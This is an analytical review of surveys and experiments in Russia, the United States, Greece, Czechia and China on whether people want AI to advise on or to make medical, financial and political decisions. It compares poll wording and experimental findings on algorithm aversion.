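| Choosing bank products | 23% | Recommends |
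| Planning savings | 19% | Recommends |
| Recording income and spending | 16% | Keeps records |
| Regular operations, such as paying bills and topping up savings | 15% | Acts for the customer |
| Repaying debts and planning a pension | 11% | Recommends |
| Important decisions, such as property, early loan repayment or investment | 9% | Recommends |

The shares add up to just over 200%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one use. No use attracted a majority, not even explaining what a document means, a task that leaves every judgement to the customer.

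The stakes seem to matter to people at least as much as who decides. More would let AI make regular payments by itself (15%) than would consult it about a home or an investment (9%). This fits Sber's poll, in which 13% were ready to give AI simple tasks and keep the hard ones for people.

There is some tension between the 9% and the 36% who would use AI for a second opinion. Perhaps respondents imagined the second opinion as a check on something they had already worked out, or had smaller decisions in mind, such as which deposit to open. The 9% may therefore understate how many would at least check a big decision with AI, though 64% did not choose the second opinion.

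VCIOM also sorted the respondents into six groups by how they would use AI. ПРАЙМ's *Более 40% россиян не готовы передавать ИИ финансовые функции, показал опрос* (2026) lists them:

- minimal readiness, with no financial function handed over to AI (45%)
- explanations, orientation and a "second opinion" (22%)
- personal budgeting, including spending, savings and planning (15%)
- checking decisions and recommendations (8%)
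- advice on many kinds of question (7%)
- broad readiness, up to handing over some powers completely (4%)

The 45% is a group that VCIOM's analysts put together, not the share who picked an answer such as "I want nothing to do with AI". Some of its members may still welcome an occasional explanation. But the group is much larger than the 9% who oppose using AI in principle, so most of its members must accept AI somewhere in society and just not want it handling their own money. The 4% who might give AI full powers over something are about as rare as the 2% in Sber's poll who would let a tested AI decide.

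Together with Sber's results, these show that approval of AI help can far exceed demand for it. If the two polls described the same population, 80% would want AI to help in important matters and 36% would want its second opinion on their finances. At least 44% of Russians would then favour AI help in principle without wanting that second opinion themselves. Using the 9% instead of the 36% would raise this minimum to 71%. These figures are rough because Sber's respondents were volunteers, but the gap would still be wide if the 80% were off by ten points.

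The people in that gap may be consistent, because it matters whom the AI is helping. A patient may want a radiologist to have software that marks suspicious shadows, because the radiologist can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, but not want to discuss the scan with a chatbot. VCIOM's finance questions are about a chatbot for the customer, who often can't judge its answer, while Sber's question covers AI advice to both professionals and the people they serve. A fair reading of the two surveys is that many Russians are content for professionals to use AI as an adviser but much less eager to use an AI adviser themselves.

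Confidence is only part of the explanation. In the finance survey, 67% believed that they manage their money better than a neural network would, so they have little reason to ask one for advice. Of the other 33%, at most 9 percentage points can be people who would turn to AI about an important decision, so at least 24% of respondents made no claim to be better with money than AI and still wouldn't ask it.

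Privacy concerns may hold some of them back. Although 54% agreed to give AI more personal information in return for more accurate recommendations, only 15% would share their account transactions. Without data on a family's income and spending, an assistant can explain how early repayment works but can only estimate whether the family can afford it.

### Age and experience

Among people aged 18 to 29, 17% would turn to AI for important financial decisions, almost twice the average. The share was 14% among people who rated their own financial literacy highly, and 21% among both experienced users of neural networks and people who pay for a subscription.

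The groups are small, so these figures are less precise than the overall result. A survey of 1,301 adults would include perhaps 200 people under 30, which puts the margin of error for the 17% at about five points. The difference from the average is probably real, and it agrees with HSE's 2021 finding that young people were more favourable towards the technology. But the survey can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it use it more and buy subscriptions.

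Even if experience with AI does build trust, that trust is limited. Nearly four in five paying subscribers, the people who know best what AI can do, would not turn to it for an important financial decision.

VCIOM's analysts expect access to matter as well. Their report on the survey sketches four ways that AI in personal finance could develop over the next two or three years, depending on how many people can get good AI and how much they trust it. ПРАЙМ describes one in which most Russians have a cheap assistant that compares different banks' offers. This could make customers more willing to switch banks, but the analysts list a habit of relying on the algorithm among the risks. In another, which they call the "closed club", only people who can pay for subscriptions and set up the tools get good help, while everyone else has only a limited assistant from their bank. The 21% figure for subscribers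 suggests that some people already have this advantage.

### How many people already ask AI

AI use is high, but estimates vary. According to RIA Novosti, 19% of internet users in VCIOM's July survey had no experience of neural networks in the past year. In the Kino Mail poll, 37% didn't use them at all, 22% used them every day, 28% several times a week and 13% at least once a month. www1.ru reported that half of VCIOM's respondents in May used AI "every day", which would be more than double Kino Mail's figure. That may be a loose translation of "in everyday life", which can include occasional use.

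Russians' use of AI for health questions is harder to measure. In the Kino Mail poll, 21% said they asked AI for advice on personal matters, which could include health problems as well as family quarrels. In Rambler&Co's July poll, 38% valued AI's advice on health, money and legal questions, which were grouped together. Neither figure shows how many people ask a chatbot about a symptom before seeing a doctor, or instead of seeing one.

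More figures are available on money, mostly from banks. VTB, Russia's second-largest bank and also state-controlled, published a survey in late November 2026 in which 65% of respondents had asked AI for financial advice. *65% россиян обращались за финансовыми советами к ИИ* (Чикало, 2026) reports that about a third had earned money from its tips, with gains of more than 20,000 rubles.

It isn't clear whether the third is a share of all respondents or only of those who had asked, in which case it would be about 22% of the total. The figure also doesn't show that the tips were good, because someone who asked a chatbot which savings account to open would have earned interest on almost any account.

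VTB's 65% is consistent with Sber's 80%. A person who asks AI about a deposit, thinks about the answer and then opens one has used AI as an adviser, the role Sber's respondents preferred. VTB's figure counts people who asked, so it doesn't measure how much they thought about the answer before acting.

The 65% is much harder to reconcile with VCIOM's finance survey, in which 44% of adults chose the most popular use and 45% would not hand over any financial function to AI. Part of the gap may come from what people count as advice. A customer who asks AI what an early repayment fee is could tell VTB that AI has given them financial advice, but tell VCIOM only that AI is good for explaining terms.

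Where the respondents live probably matters too. In February 2026, VTB surveyed 1,500 adults in places with more than 100,000 inhabitants, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026). Only about half of Russians live in places that large, and people in villages and small towns tend to be older and are less likely to be online. If VTB drew its November sample the same way, and people elsewhere were half as likely to have asked AI about money, the national figure would be about 49%. That would fit within the roughly 55% of adults whom VCIOM placed outside the "minimal readiness" group.

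No such adjustment makes the figure from Russian Standard credible. The private bank, best known for consumer loans, found in its November 2026 survey that the share of Russians who trust AI to plan a budget had risen from 19% to 60%, according to Kommersant's *Россияне стали больше доверять ИИ финансовые задачи* (2026) ("Russians have come to trust AI more with financial tasks"). In VCIOM's survey less than three months earlier, 19% were ready to use AI for planning savings and 16% for recording income and spending. Opinions on AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026 on the questions VCIOM repeated, so trust in AI budgeting is very unlikely to have tripled across the country. The rise more plausibly came from a change in the bank's question or in the kind of people who answered it.

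Before the 2026 St Petersburg International Economic Forum, the bank VTB surveyed Russians about humanoid robots in its branches, and nearly 80% said they would use one. www1.ru's *Without human involvement* (2026) reports that willingness varied by task. 74% were happy to hear about deposit terms from a robot, 61% to report fraud to one, and 57% to let one open an account or order a card. But 34% would not trust a robot to process a loan or mortgage, and 47% did not want one to resolve a complaint.

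More people were put off by the idea of a robot handling a complaint than a mortgage application. Processing a mortgage application means handling papers, and the robot need not decide whether to lend. A complaint usually means that something has already gone wrong, perhaps because of a machine, and the customer wants somebody with the authority to fix it. Similarly, Sber's respondents ranked access to a human specialist first when asked what would increase their trust.

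Both banks, like Sber, have a commercial reason to show that customers are comfortable with AI. Their figures may well be accurate for the people they questioned. VTB's deputy chairman, Vadim Kulik, reasonably argues that use can run ahead of attitudes because people start using a service before they try to work out how it functions. But VCIOM's survey is the better guide to how many Russians nationwide want AI's advice on money, because it covered adults in general and offered them a range of uses, from explaining a term to paying the bills.

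## How people in other countries answer

People elsewhere also want humans to make important decisions, but it is hard to tell whether Russians want this more or less than others do, because pollsters in different countries rarely ask the same question. VCIOM did once repeat an American poll on AI in medicine.

### Russians and Americans on the same question

In December 2022 Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. IT-Online reports that 60% would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. Pew published the results in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*.

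VCIOM asked 1,600 Russian adults the question by phone on 8 October, apparently in 2023, the year GxP News gives for VCIOM's results on a related question. According to bizon.ru, 49% would be uncomfortable and 40% comfortable.

The 11-point gap in discomfort probably overstates the difference. Almost the same share was comfortable in both countries, but 11% of Russians gave neither answer, compared with 1% of Americans. The Americans answered online, while the Russians spoke to an interviewer, who will usually accept "I don't know". If the undecided Russians had split like the rest, about 55% would have been uncomfortable. If they had all been uncomfortable, the Russian figure would have been 60%, the same as the American figure.

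Both pollsters also asked what effects people expected AI to have in healthcare.

| Expected effect of AI on | Russians: better | Russians: worse | Americans: better | Americans: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 40% | 17% | 38% | 33% |
| Medical errors | 44% | 16% | 40% | 27% |
| Security of patients' data | 31% | 20% | 22% | 37% |

Americans were nearly as hopeful as Russians about AI's effect on patients' health and medical errors, but many more of them expected harm. The share of pessimists was 16 points higher among Americans for health and 17 points higher for data security. Even if about 11% of Russians were undecided on these questions as well, that wouldn't fully explain either gap. So Americans do seem to have been more afraid of what AI might do in medicine.

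The comfort question is mostly about AI in an advisory role, since a doctor who relies on AI can still have the final say. Even so, half of Russians were uncomfortable with the idea. If their views were the same in November 2026, when 80% of Sber's respondents wanted AI to help but not decide, at least 29% of Russians would want AI's help in important matters and also be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on it. Perhaps people took "rely" to mean that the doctor couldn't ignore the AI, but didn't read "help" that way.

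These results are dated, because the American fieldwork began less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out and AI's medical abilities have changed a great deal since.

### Newer American figures

Americans seem to have become less willing to have AI involved in their care. In a 2026 poll by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% were open to it, down from 52% in 2024, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,007 people, according to HealthDay. If the 2024 poll was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so the ten-point fall is probably not due to chance.

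Russian opinion on AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, according to VCIOM's repeated questions. The two countries may therefore differ more on medical AI than they did in the matched comparison, but only repeating the original question could show whether they do.

In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 72% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them when it uses AI in their care. At least eight in ten wanted to know about uses that can directly affect care or medical decisions, such as analysing scans. Many would also like more say over whether AI has any part in their healthcare, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026).

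This demand is easy to miss in Sber's question, which contrasts AI with "a person" without specifying who that person is. A hospital could give its doctors the final say over every AI recommendation and still leave patients no choice about whether AI analyzes their scans. Someone who wants "people" to decide may mean the doctor or themselves.

Many Americans also consult AI on their own. Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly all who use them for health information find them at least somewhat helpful. In the Ohio State poll, a much higher share, 62%, use AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. Different wording may explain part of the gap, since people who ask a chatbot about a rash might not call it a diagnosis.

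If the 62% is a share of everyone in the poll, at least a fifth of Americans ask AI about their symptoms but are not open to its use in their care. These positions can be consistent, because people can ignore a chatbot's answer about a symptom but may not know that their hospital has used AI.

### How a change of question reverses the gap

On the matched question, Americans are more cautious than Russians by 11 points. Comparing VCIOM's latest result with the American one suggests the opposite, but the two questions differ. In July 2026, 82% of Russians wanted AI only as a support tool in matters of life and health, 22 points more than the 60% of Americans who had been uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI.

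Replacing one Russian question with another moves the gap by 33 points and reverses its direction. The surveys are about three years apart, but Russian opinion was so steady in that time that most of the shift must come from the wording. The two Russian results don't conflict, since a patient may be comfortable with a doctor relying on AI precisely because the doctor still makes the decision.

### Greece: medicine and credit separately

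*Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) ("What Greeks believe about artificial intelligence"), a survey commissioned by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, asks about medicine and credit separately. The pollster Metron Analysis questioned 1,103 people aged 17 and over between 4 and 9 May 2026. It phoned some of them on randomly generated numbers and drew the rest from an online panel. The 96% who had heard of AI said whether its use in each of nine areas should be banned, allowed under conditions or unrestricted.

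| Area | Ban | Use under conditions | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis and treatment (instead of a doctor) | 47.9% | 45% | 6.3% |
| Evaluating employees | 38.4% | 54.1% | 6.7% |
| Assessing pupils and students | 36.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Driving automated vehicles | 35.4% | 53.2% | 9% |
| Court decisions and legal disputes | 35.3% | 55.3% | 7.6% |
| Defence and policing | 34.6% | 56.4% | 7% |
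| Rating the creditworthiness of businesspeople | 24.5% | 61% | 9.6% |
| Managing crises such as fires and earthquakes | 19.7% | 60.3% | 18.5% |
| Education | 11.4% | 76% | 11.6% |

Nearly twice as many Greeks would ban AI from replacing a doctor as would ban it from rating a businessperson's credit. Sber's single figure for "medicine or finance" could easily hide a similar difference among Russians. But a credit rating is only one input to a loan decision, and the Greek respondents might have been stricter about an AI that refuses the loan.

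The words "instead of a doctor" probably matter too, because medicine is the only item on the list that mentions replacing anyone. The figure for courts is probably lower because many respondents pictured a judge using AI. It would be odd if Greeks minded an AI judge less than an AI doctor.

Greeks who use AI were slightly less strict than those who don't. Among users, 44% would ban it from replacing a doctor, compared with 57% of non-users, and only 7% of users wanted unrestricted use. Similarly, VCIOM found that most Russians who pay for AI would not consult it about an important financial decision.

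In Russia, young people were more willing to turn to AI, but 55% of Greeks aged 17 to 24 would ban it from replacing a doctor, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest group had fewer than a hundred people, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that young Greeks are keener on AI doctors.

Metron Analysis also asked who should be responsible if AI causes harm in any of these areas. Half of respondents chose the AI company, 27% the user and 20% the state. In a hospital where AI advises doctors, the user might well be the doctor. In that case, some of those who want a doctor to have the final say would presumably also hold the doctor liable for following bad advice.

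### Czechia: how much independence AI should have

CVVM, the public opinion centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, came closer to asking who should decide when it asked in spring 2026 how much autonomy AI should have in various areas. According to CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Czechs most often wanted AI either to assist people or not to be used at all, and only a small proportion supported letting it operate fully autonomously.

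The sample is good because CVVM recruits its panel by picking buildings, households and household members at random, as *Umělá inteligence (AI)* (Katrňáková and Marek, 2026) describes. Between 27 March and 8 April, 1,031 people aged 15 and over took part. CVVM told them that "AI" in the questions meant generative AI, such as ChatGPT.

Some of its topics overlap with those in VCIOM's May 2026 survey of where Russians think AI doesn't belong.

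| Subject | Czechs against any use | Russians against |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the state | 60% | 59% |
| Faith | 51% | 73% |
| Love | 49% | 77% |

The figures for government are almost identical. The gap is largest on love, where the questions also differ most. CVVM asked about choosing a partner on dating apps, while VCIOM asked about matters of love in general. Dating apps already use algorithms to choose whose profiles a user sees, so AI seems less of an intrusion there than in a marriage. The questions on faith are closer in wording, and Czechs are among the least religious people in Europe, so that gap may reflect a real difference in opinion.

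CVVM's respondents were also much more accepting of AI in technical tasks. Only 8% opposed any use of it in forecasting extreme weather, 14% in developing new medicines and 16% in identifying criminal suspects. Russians made much the same distinction in VCIOM's May survey. Similarly, 81% of respondents to the Greek survey would let the police use AI to recognise faces in serious cases.

An earlier poll by Ipsos (2025) found that about eight in ten Czechs would feel uncomfortable with an AI mayor or prime minister, and a similar share with an AI as their direct boss. This fits the Kino Mail finding that most respondents weren't ready to let AI run a city.

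Education seems to affect opinions about AI differently in different countries. Czechs with a university degree were more uncomfortable than others with most of the AI roles Ipsos described. In Greece, people with postgraduate degrees were the least likely to support banning AI from replacing a doctor (40%, compared with 52% of those with no more than a secondary education).

Czechs may also have reservations about AI advice. In the CVVM survey, 81% agreed that using AI makes people worse at thinking and making decisions, according to Katrňáková and Marek. That worry applies to advice too, because someone who follows AI recommendations every day gets little practice at deciding without them.

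### Trust in AI and the case of China

Countries differ much more when pollsters ask about trust in AI. ANR-Lab, a research group at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

High trust in AI in China doesn't show that most Chinese people want it to make medical or financial decisions. Trusting AI can mean expecting it to be useful, expecting the state and companies to keep it under control, or trusting a hospital where doctors check what it produces. Chinese patients might be more comfortable than Americans with a doctor who relies on AI and still agree with Americans that the doctor should decide. The preference for human decisions may still be weaker in countries with high trust in AI, and the surveys from Russia, Greece, Czechia and the United States can't rule that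 out.

The best-supported difference among those four countries is that Americans expected more harm from medical AI than Russians did. Russians and Czechs plausibly differ on faith. The evidence doesn't show that Russians are unusually keen to have people, rather than AI, make decisions.

### Support for automated decisions

In the Greek survey, free use of AI did not have majority support in any area. Support was highest, at 18.5%, for managing crises, where speed can matter more than care. In CVVM's Czech survey, support for full autonomy was low in every area.

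In the six months before an international study by the consultancy EY, 16% of respondents had used AI systems that perform tasks independently, according to BB.LV's *People Are Already Allowing AI to Pay Bills and Make Decisions* (2026). Examples of these tasks include choosing products and finding discounts, which have much lower stakes than diagnosing cancer.

Among Greeks, 51% would allow AI "instead of a doctor," either freely or under conditions. In the Sber poll, only 2% would let a tested AI decide.

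Greeks are very unlikely to be 25 times as willing as Russians to have an AI doctor. Sber's respondents could choose "help but not decide", but the Greek respondents could not, so those who wanted AI to assist doctors had to choose between a ban and "use under conditions". Many of the 45% who chose conditions may have meant that a doctor must approve what the AI proposes, which is much the same arrangement the Russians wanted.

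## Experiments that change who makes the decision

Polls show that most people want a person to make important decisions, but they don't show why, or how much of the result comes from the wording. In an experiment, each participant usually sees only one version of a decision. For example, researchers could give 300 people a short story about a bank refusing a loan. A third would read that a loan officer refused it, a third that AI did, and a third that a loan officer did so on AI's advice. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, the groups should be alike in age, income and opinions about technology. If the groups' views on how fair the refusal was differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from AI's role.

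Random assignment also makes relying on volunteers less of a problem. People who sign up for online studies may be as unrepresentative as the visitors who answered Sber's poll. But the volunteers who read about a doctor are much like those who read about an AI, so comparing the two groups is still valid, at least for people like them. The main weakness of these experiments is that participants only imagine the decision and aren't affected by it.

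### Machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, reported nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and usually paid them 20 or 30 cents. In most of the studies, each participant read about a life-or-death decision made by either a person or a machine. The participant then rated whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 (least acceptable) to 5.

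The table gives the average scores from five of these comparisons, each with about 240 participants before exclusions. Cohen's d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Person | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
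| Parole for a prisoner | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Terrorist survives, four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Participants rated the machine lower every time, even when the operation succeeded, so they weren't only reacting to failures. The gap was smaller in medicine than in the other fields, but still substantial. The doctor's score was also fairly low when the child died. In the story nobody could reach the parents, and some participants may have felt that only the parents should accept a 5% risk of killing their child.

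In one study, Bigman and Gray tested the advisory role by asking 100 people who should make the decision in the surgery story. Four chose the machine, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the machine's advice. This was really a small poll, since everyone saw all three options, but unlike Sber's, it let respondents reject AI. About a third did, with a margin of error of nine points. The results otherwise look similar, since 96% of the Americans and Canadians wanted a doctor to decide and 93% of Sber's respondents would keep hard decisions with people.

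Bigman and Gray suggest that people object because they think a moral decision needs a mind that can both think and feel. When the child died, participants rated the machine's capacity to feel at 1.12 out of 5 and the doctor's at 3.96. Differences in perceived mind statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. Yet giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions hardly helped (2.43 against 2.29 for an emotionless version, a difference that could be chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with apparent feelings may be unsettling, which could have cancelled out the benefit. Participants also found it less acceptable for a human officer to decide if he had little capacity for feeling (2.76) than if he had a lot (3.24), so the objection isn't entirely about machines.

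More recent work limits the finding to certain kinds of moral task. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, separate making a moral decision from "moral compliance", or applying rules that people have already settled. In their last study, 302 US residents imagined a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had adopted clear outside standards and needed someone to enforce them, and the other half that it had no such standards yet and needed someone to work them out. Participants then used a slider to rate who would produce more ethical results, from 0 (a human) to 100 (AI).

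The average was 47 for enforcing the rules and 34 for setting them, a difference of 0.34 in Cohen's d. The 47 is on the human side of the midpoint, but too close to it to be distinguished from no preference. In the same researchers' other studies, people responded somewhat better to companies that used AI rather than a human to enforce ethical rules. The advantage was small, about 0.2 in Cohen's d, where the researchers tried to control what participants thought of the enforcer's motives.

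Participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. When the job was enforcement, 35% wrote that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% when the job was setting the rules. The share who wrote that moral decisions need a human rose from 33% for enforcement to 52% for setting the rules. Refusing every loan application that fails a published rule is close to enforcement, but weighing a child's paralysis against a risk of death is not. This difference could help explain why 61% of VCIOM's respondents in May were ready to entrust AI with forecasting the weather and detecting financial crime. But borrowers may be less willing to believe that a lender's software has no ulterior motives, because the bank that sets its rules has motives of its own.

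People also care what kind of advice a machine gives. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. They found that people expect AI advisers to judge actions by the total good they do, and distrust advisers who reason that way. A hospital that used AI to recommend who should get its last intensive-care bed could therefore meet resistance even if doctors kept the final say.

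### AI that replaces a doctor and AI that supports one

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on patients. The experiments compared care from a person with the same care from AI, in cases ranging from stress to heart surgery. Participants were less likely to use the AI, and would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than the reverse.

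In one experiment, participants chose among healthcare providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature contributed to a provider's appeal. The scores were −29.8 for being an AI, 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for price. Provider type mattered most and accuracy nearly as much, even though the most and least accurate providers were only six percentage points apart.

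Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, interpreted the same data more favourably to AI. In three experiments, on skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (the first provider, always human) to 7 (the second), with 4 meaning no preference. When the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human, the average answer favoured the AI in all six comparisons, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. The providers' relative accuracy explained roughly 45% to 48% of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained, compared with 13% to 22% for whether the second provider was human or AI.

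Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they never claimed people always reject AI. They argue that people count being an AI against a provider, but that a large enough advantage in accuracy can make up for it. The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Participants preferred a better AI to a worse doctor, as Pezzo and Beckstead argue, but less strongly than they would have preferred a second doctor who was as good as the AI.

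The result closest to Sber's headline came from the last experiment in Longoni and colleagues' 2019 series. They found that resistance to AI disappeared when it only supported a decision by a human provider.

Newer experiments suggest it doesn't always. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice labeled "AI", "human physician" or "human + AI". They rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic under either label that mentioned AI than under "human physician". One possible reason for the conflict with the 2019 result is that "human + AI" leaves unclear who made the decision. A reader could imagine a doctor consulting AI, or a doctor approving a chatbot's answer.

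Two German experiments help explain when AI support bothers people. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations. Depending on the group, the doctor worked without AI, with AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or with AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor made the final diagnosis in all three groups.

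Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Both versions are advisory, so people evidently distinguish AI that explains from AI that recommends. In the second experiment, with 570 people, the drawback of a suggested diagnosis disappeared if the doctor had examined the images before looking at the AI's output. Participants explained in their own words that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor. (Trials with real doctors can test whether that fear is justified.)

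The effect was modest, at just over a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants were about equally willing to follow the doctor's advice in both cases (5.42 and 5.62, a difference that could be due to chance). Slightly lower trust in a decision may therefore not stop a patient from taking the eye drops.

An experiment in China covered more of the range between advising and deciding. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (2026) describes a national survey that varied how much of a family doctor's service AI performed. People's intention to seek care was fairly stable while AI played a small part, then dropped sharply once it became the main decision-maker. Presenting the AI as a specialised medical model made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Edelman found high general trust in AI in China, but people there evidently still care whether AI makes the medical decision.

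### Dividing the European Union's budget

Government decisions bind everyone, unlike a decision about a single patient or borrower. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested this case in a preregistered online experiment with 572 people. In one version politicians decided how to divide the EU budget among policy areas, in another AI decided, and in the third politicians chose among options that AI had suggested.

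The researchers measured legitimacy in three senses: whether citizens have a say ("input"), whether the process is open and accountable ("throughput") and whether the results are good ("output"). Participants tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated politicians who used AI's suggestions as highly as politicians without AI on process and results, but lower on whether citizens have a say.

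With around 190 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 in Cohen's d, so AI advice may have had small effects on the other two measures as well. The effect on citizens' say appeared even though politicians still made the final decision. But an adviser that draws up the options rules out all others before the politicians choose. Starke and Lünich point out that citizens may feel they have little influence over the data and criteria an AI system uses. Patients could feel the same way in a hospital where AI lists three treatments and the doctor picks one.

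The researchers also warn that people may reject an AI system that works well, fairly and openly. In the Russian poll, most respondents likewise wouldn't let AI run a city even if it did so better than a person. People are especially likely to reject AI for setting a budget. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that whether people consider an automated decision fair depends heavily on the field, the task and the stakes. It cites a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. Dividing public money among regions, farmers and scientists is more like hiring and evaluating employees than scheduling work.

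### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 to describe people's preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. In their experiments, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

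In 2018 the same three researchers reduced the aversion by letting participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly, and giving them more freedom to make changes didn't increase their willingness much further. They seem to have wanted at least a little control over the result.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation, which is nearly the opposite of aversion. Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters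 relied on the advice less than other people did.

Differences in how much control participants gave up explain most of the conflict. Those who showed appreciation used the algorithm as an adviser and kept the final say, while the participants in 2015 had to stake money on its forecasts without changing them. The 2018 experiments connect the two results by showing that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had a little control over its output. People can therefore want an algorithm's advice and refuse to be bound by it without contradicting themselves, and 80% of Sber's respondents said they wanted this arrangement.

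People's experience with the algorithm and the type of task also matter. People who have just watched an algorithm fail trust it less than people who know only that it is an algorithm. Guessing a weight has a right answer that nobody has feelings about, unlike judging an employee or granting parole. But advice can have influence even on moral questions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice swayed people whether or not it came with reasons.

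Logg and her colleagues found that people's appreciation of algorithms was weaker when they weighed the advice against their own judgement. This may explain some of the Russian results on money, since two-thirds of VCIOM's respondents thought they managed their money better than AI would and so had an opinion of their own to weigh against its advice.

The 2018 finding is slightly worrying for anyone who wants human control to have a real effect. If being able to adjust the output slightly is enough to satisfy people, a bank could win customers' acceptance with a final say that changes very little. A loan officer who can alter a credit limit by 5% but can't reverse a refusal may reassure customers without protecting them from a wrong refusal.

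### Doubts about accuracy and the unusual case

People may want a human to decide simply because they expect AI to make more mistakes. If so, telling them that it makes fewer should change their minds. Bigman and Gray tried this with 201 people, who chose whether a doctor or a machine should decide about surgery. Only 7% chose the machine when both had a success rate of 75%. But 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

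This very large shift suggests that much of the resistance would fade as AI improves. Still, 28% chose the doctor even though the machine would have made the right decision for 20 more children in every hundred. Some may not have believed the figure, and others presumably cared about something besides the success rate.

The result also depended on seeing the two success rates side by side. In a second version, each participant read about only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and learned that the average doctor's rate was 75%. The higher rate then made no clear difference for either the machine or the doctor. A machine with the 95% rate scored 2.63 for acceptability and an ordinary doctor scored 2.94, although that gap could be chance. Participants therefore seem to have treated who may decide as a separate question from who decides best.

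Patients are usually in the second group's position. They go to one clinic, which uses one system, and nobody shows them a doctor's error rate next to the AI's. Greater accuracy would therefore weaken this objection mainly where people can compare the two. Almost a quarter of Sber's respondents said published independent tests would do most to raise their trust, but such tests would probably have little effect unless they also reported human results.

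The 72% is also far higher than the 2% in Sber's poll who would let a tested AI decide. Bigman and Gray's American and Canadian participants had to choose between the doctor and the machine, and they had exact numbers. Sber's respondents, who were told only that the AI had "checked reliability", could also choose AI that helps. Many of the 72% might have picked a doctor advised by the 95% machine if that had been an option.

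Another reason for wanting a person rather than AI is the belief that one's own case is unusual. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the worry that AI will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is particular about them. In their experiments, resistance to AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the care was for someone else.

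Patients in focus groups give much the same reason. *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* (2025) describes participants who thought doctors were better able to judge whether a result suits the individual patient. In the German eye-clinic experiment, though, where a doctor made the final diagnosis, the worry that care neglected the patient's uniqueness was fairly mild. Average agreement was 3.24 out of 7 when AI suggested a diagnosis and 2.93 when it didn't.

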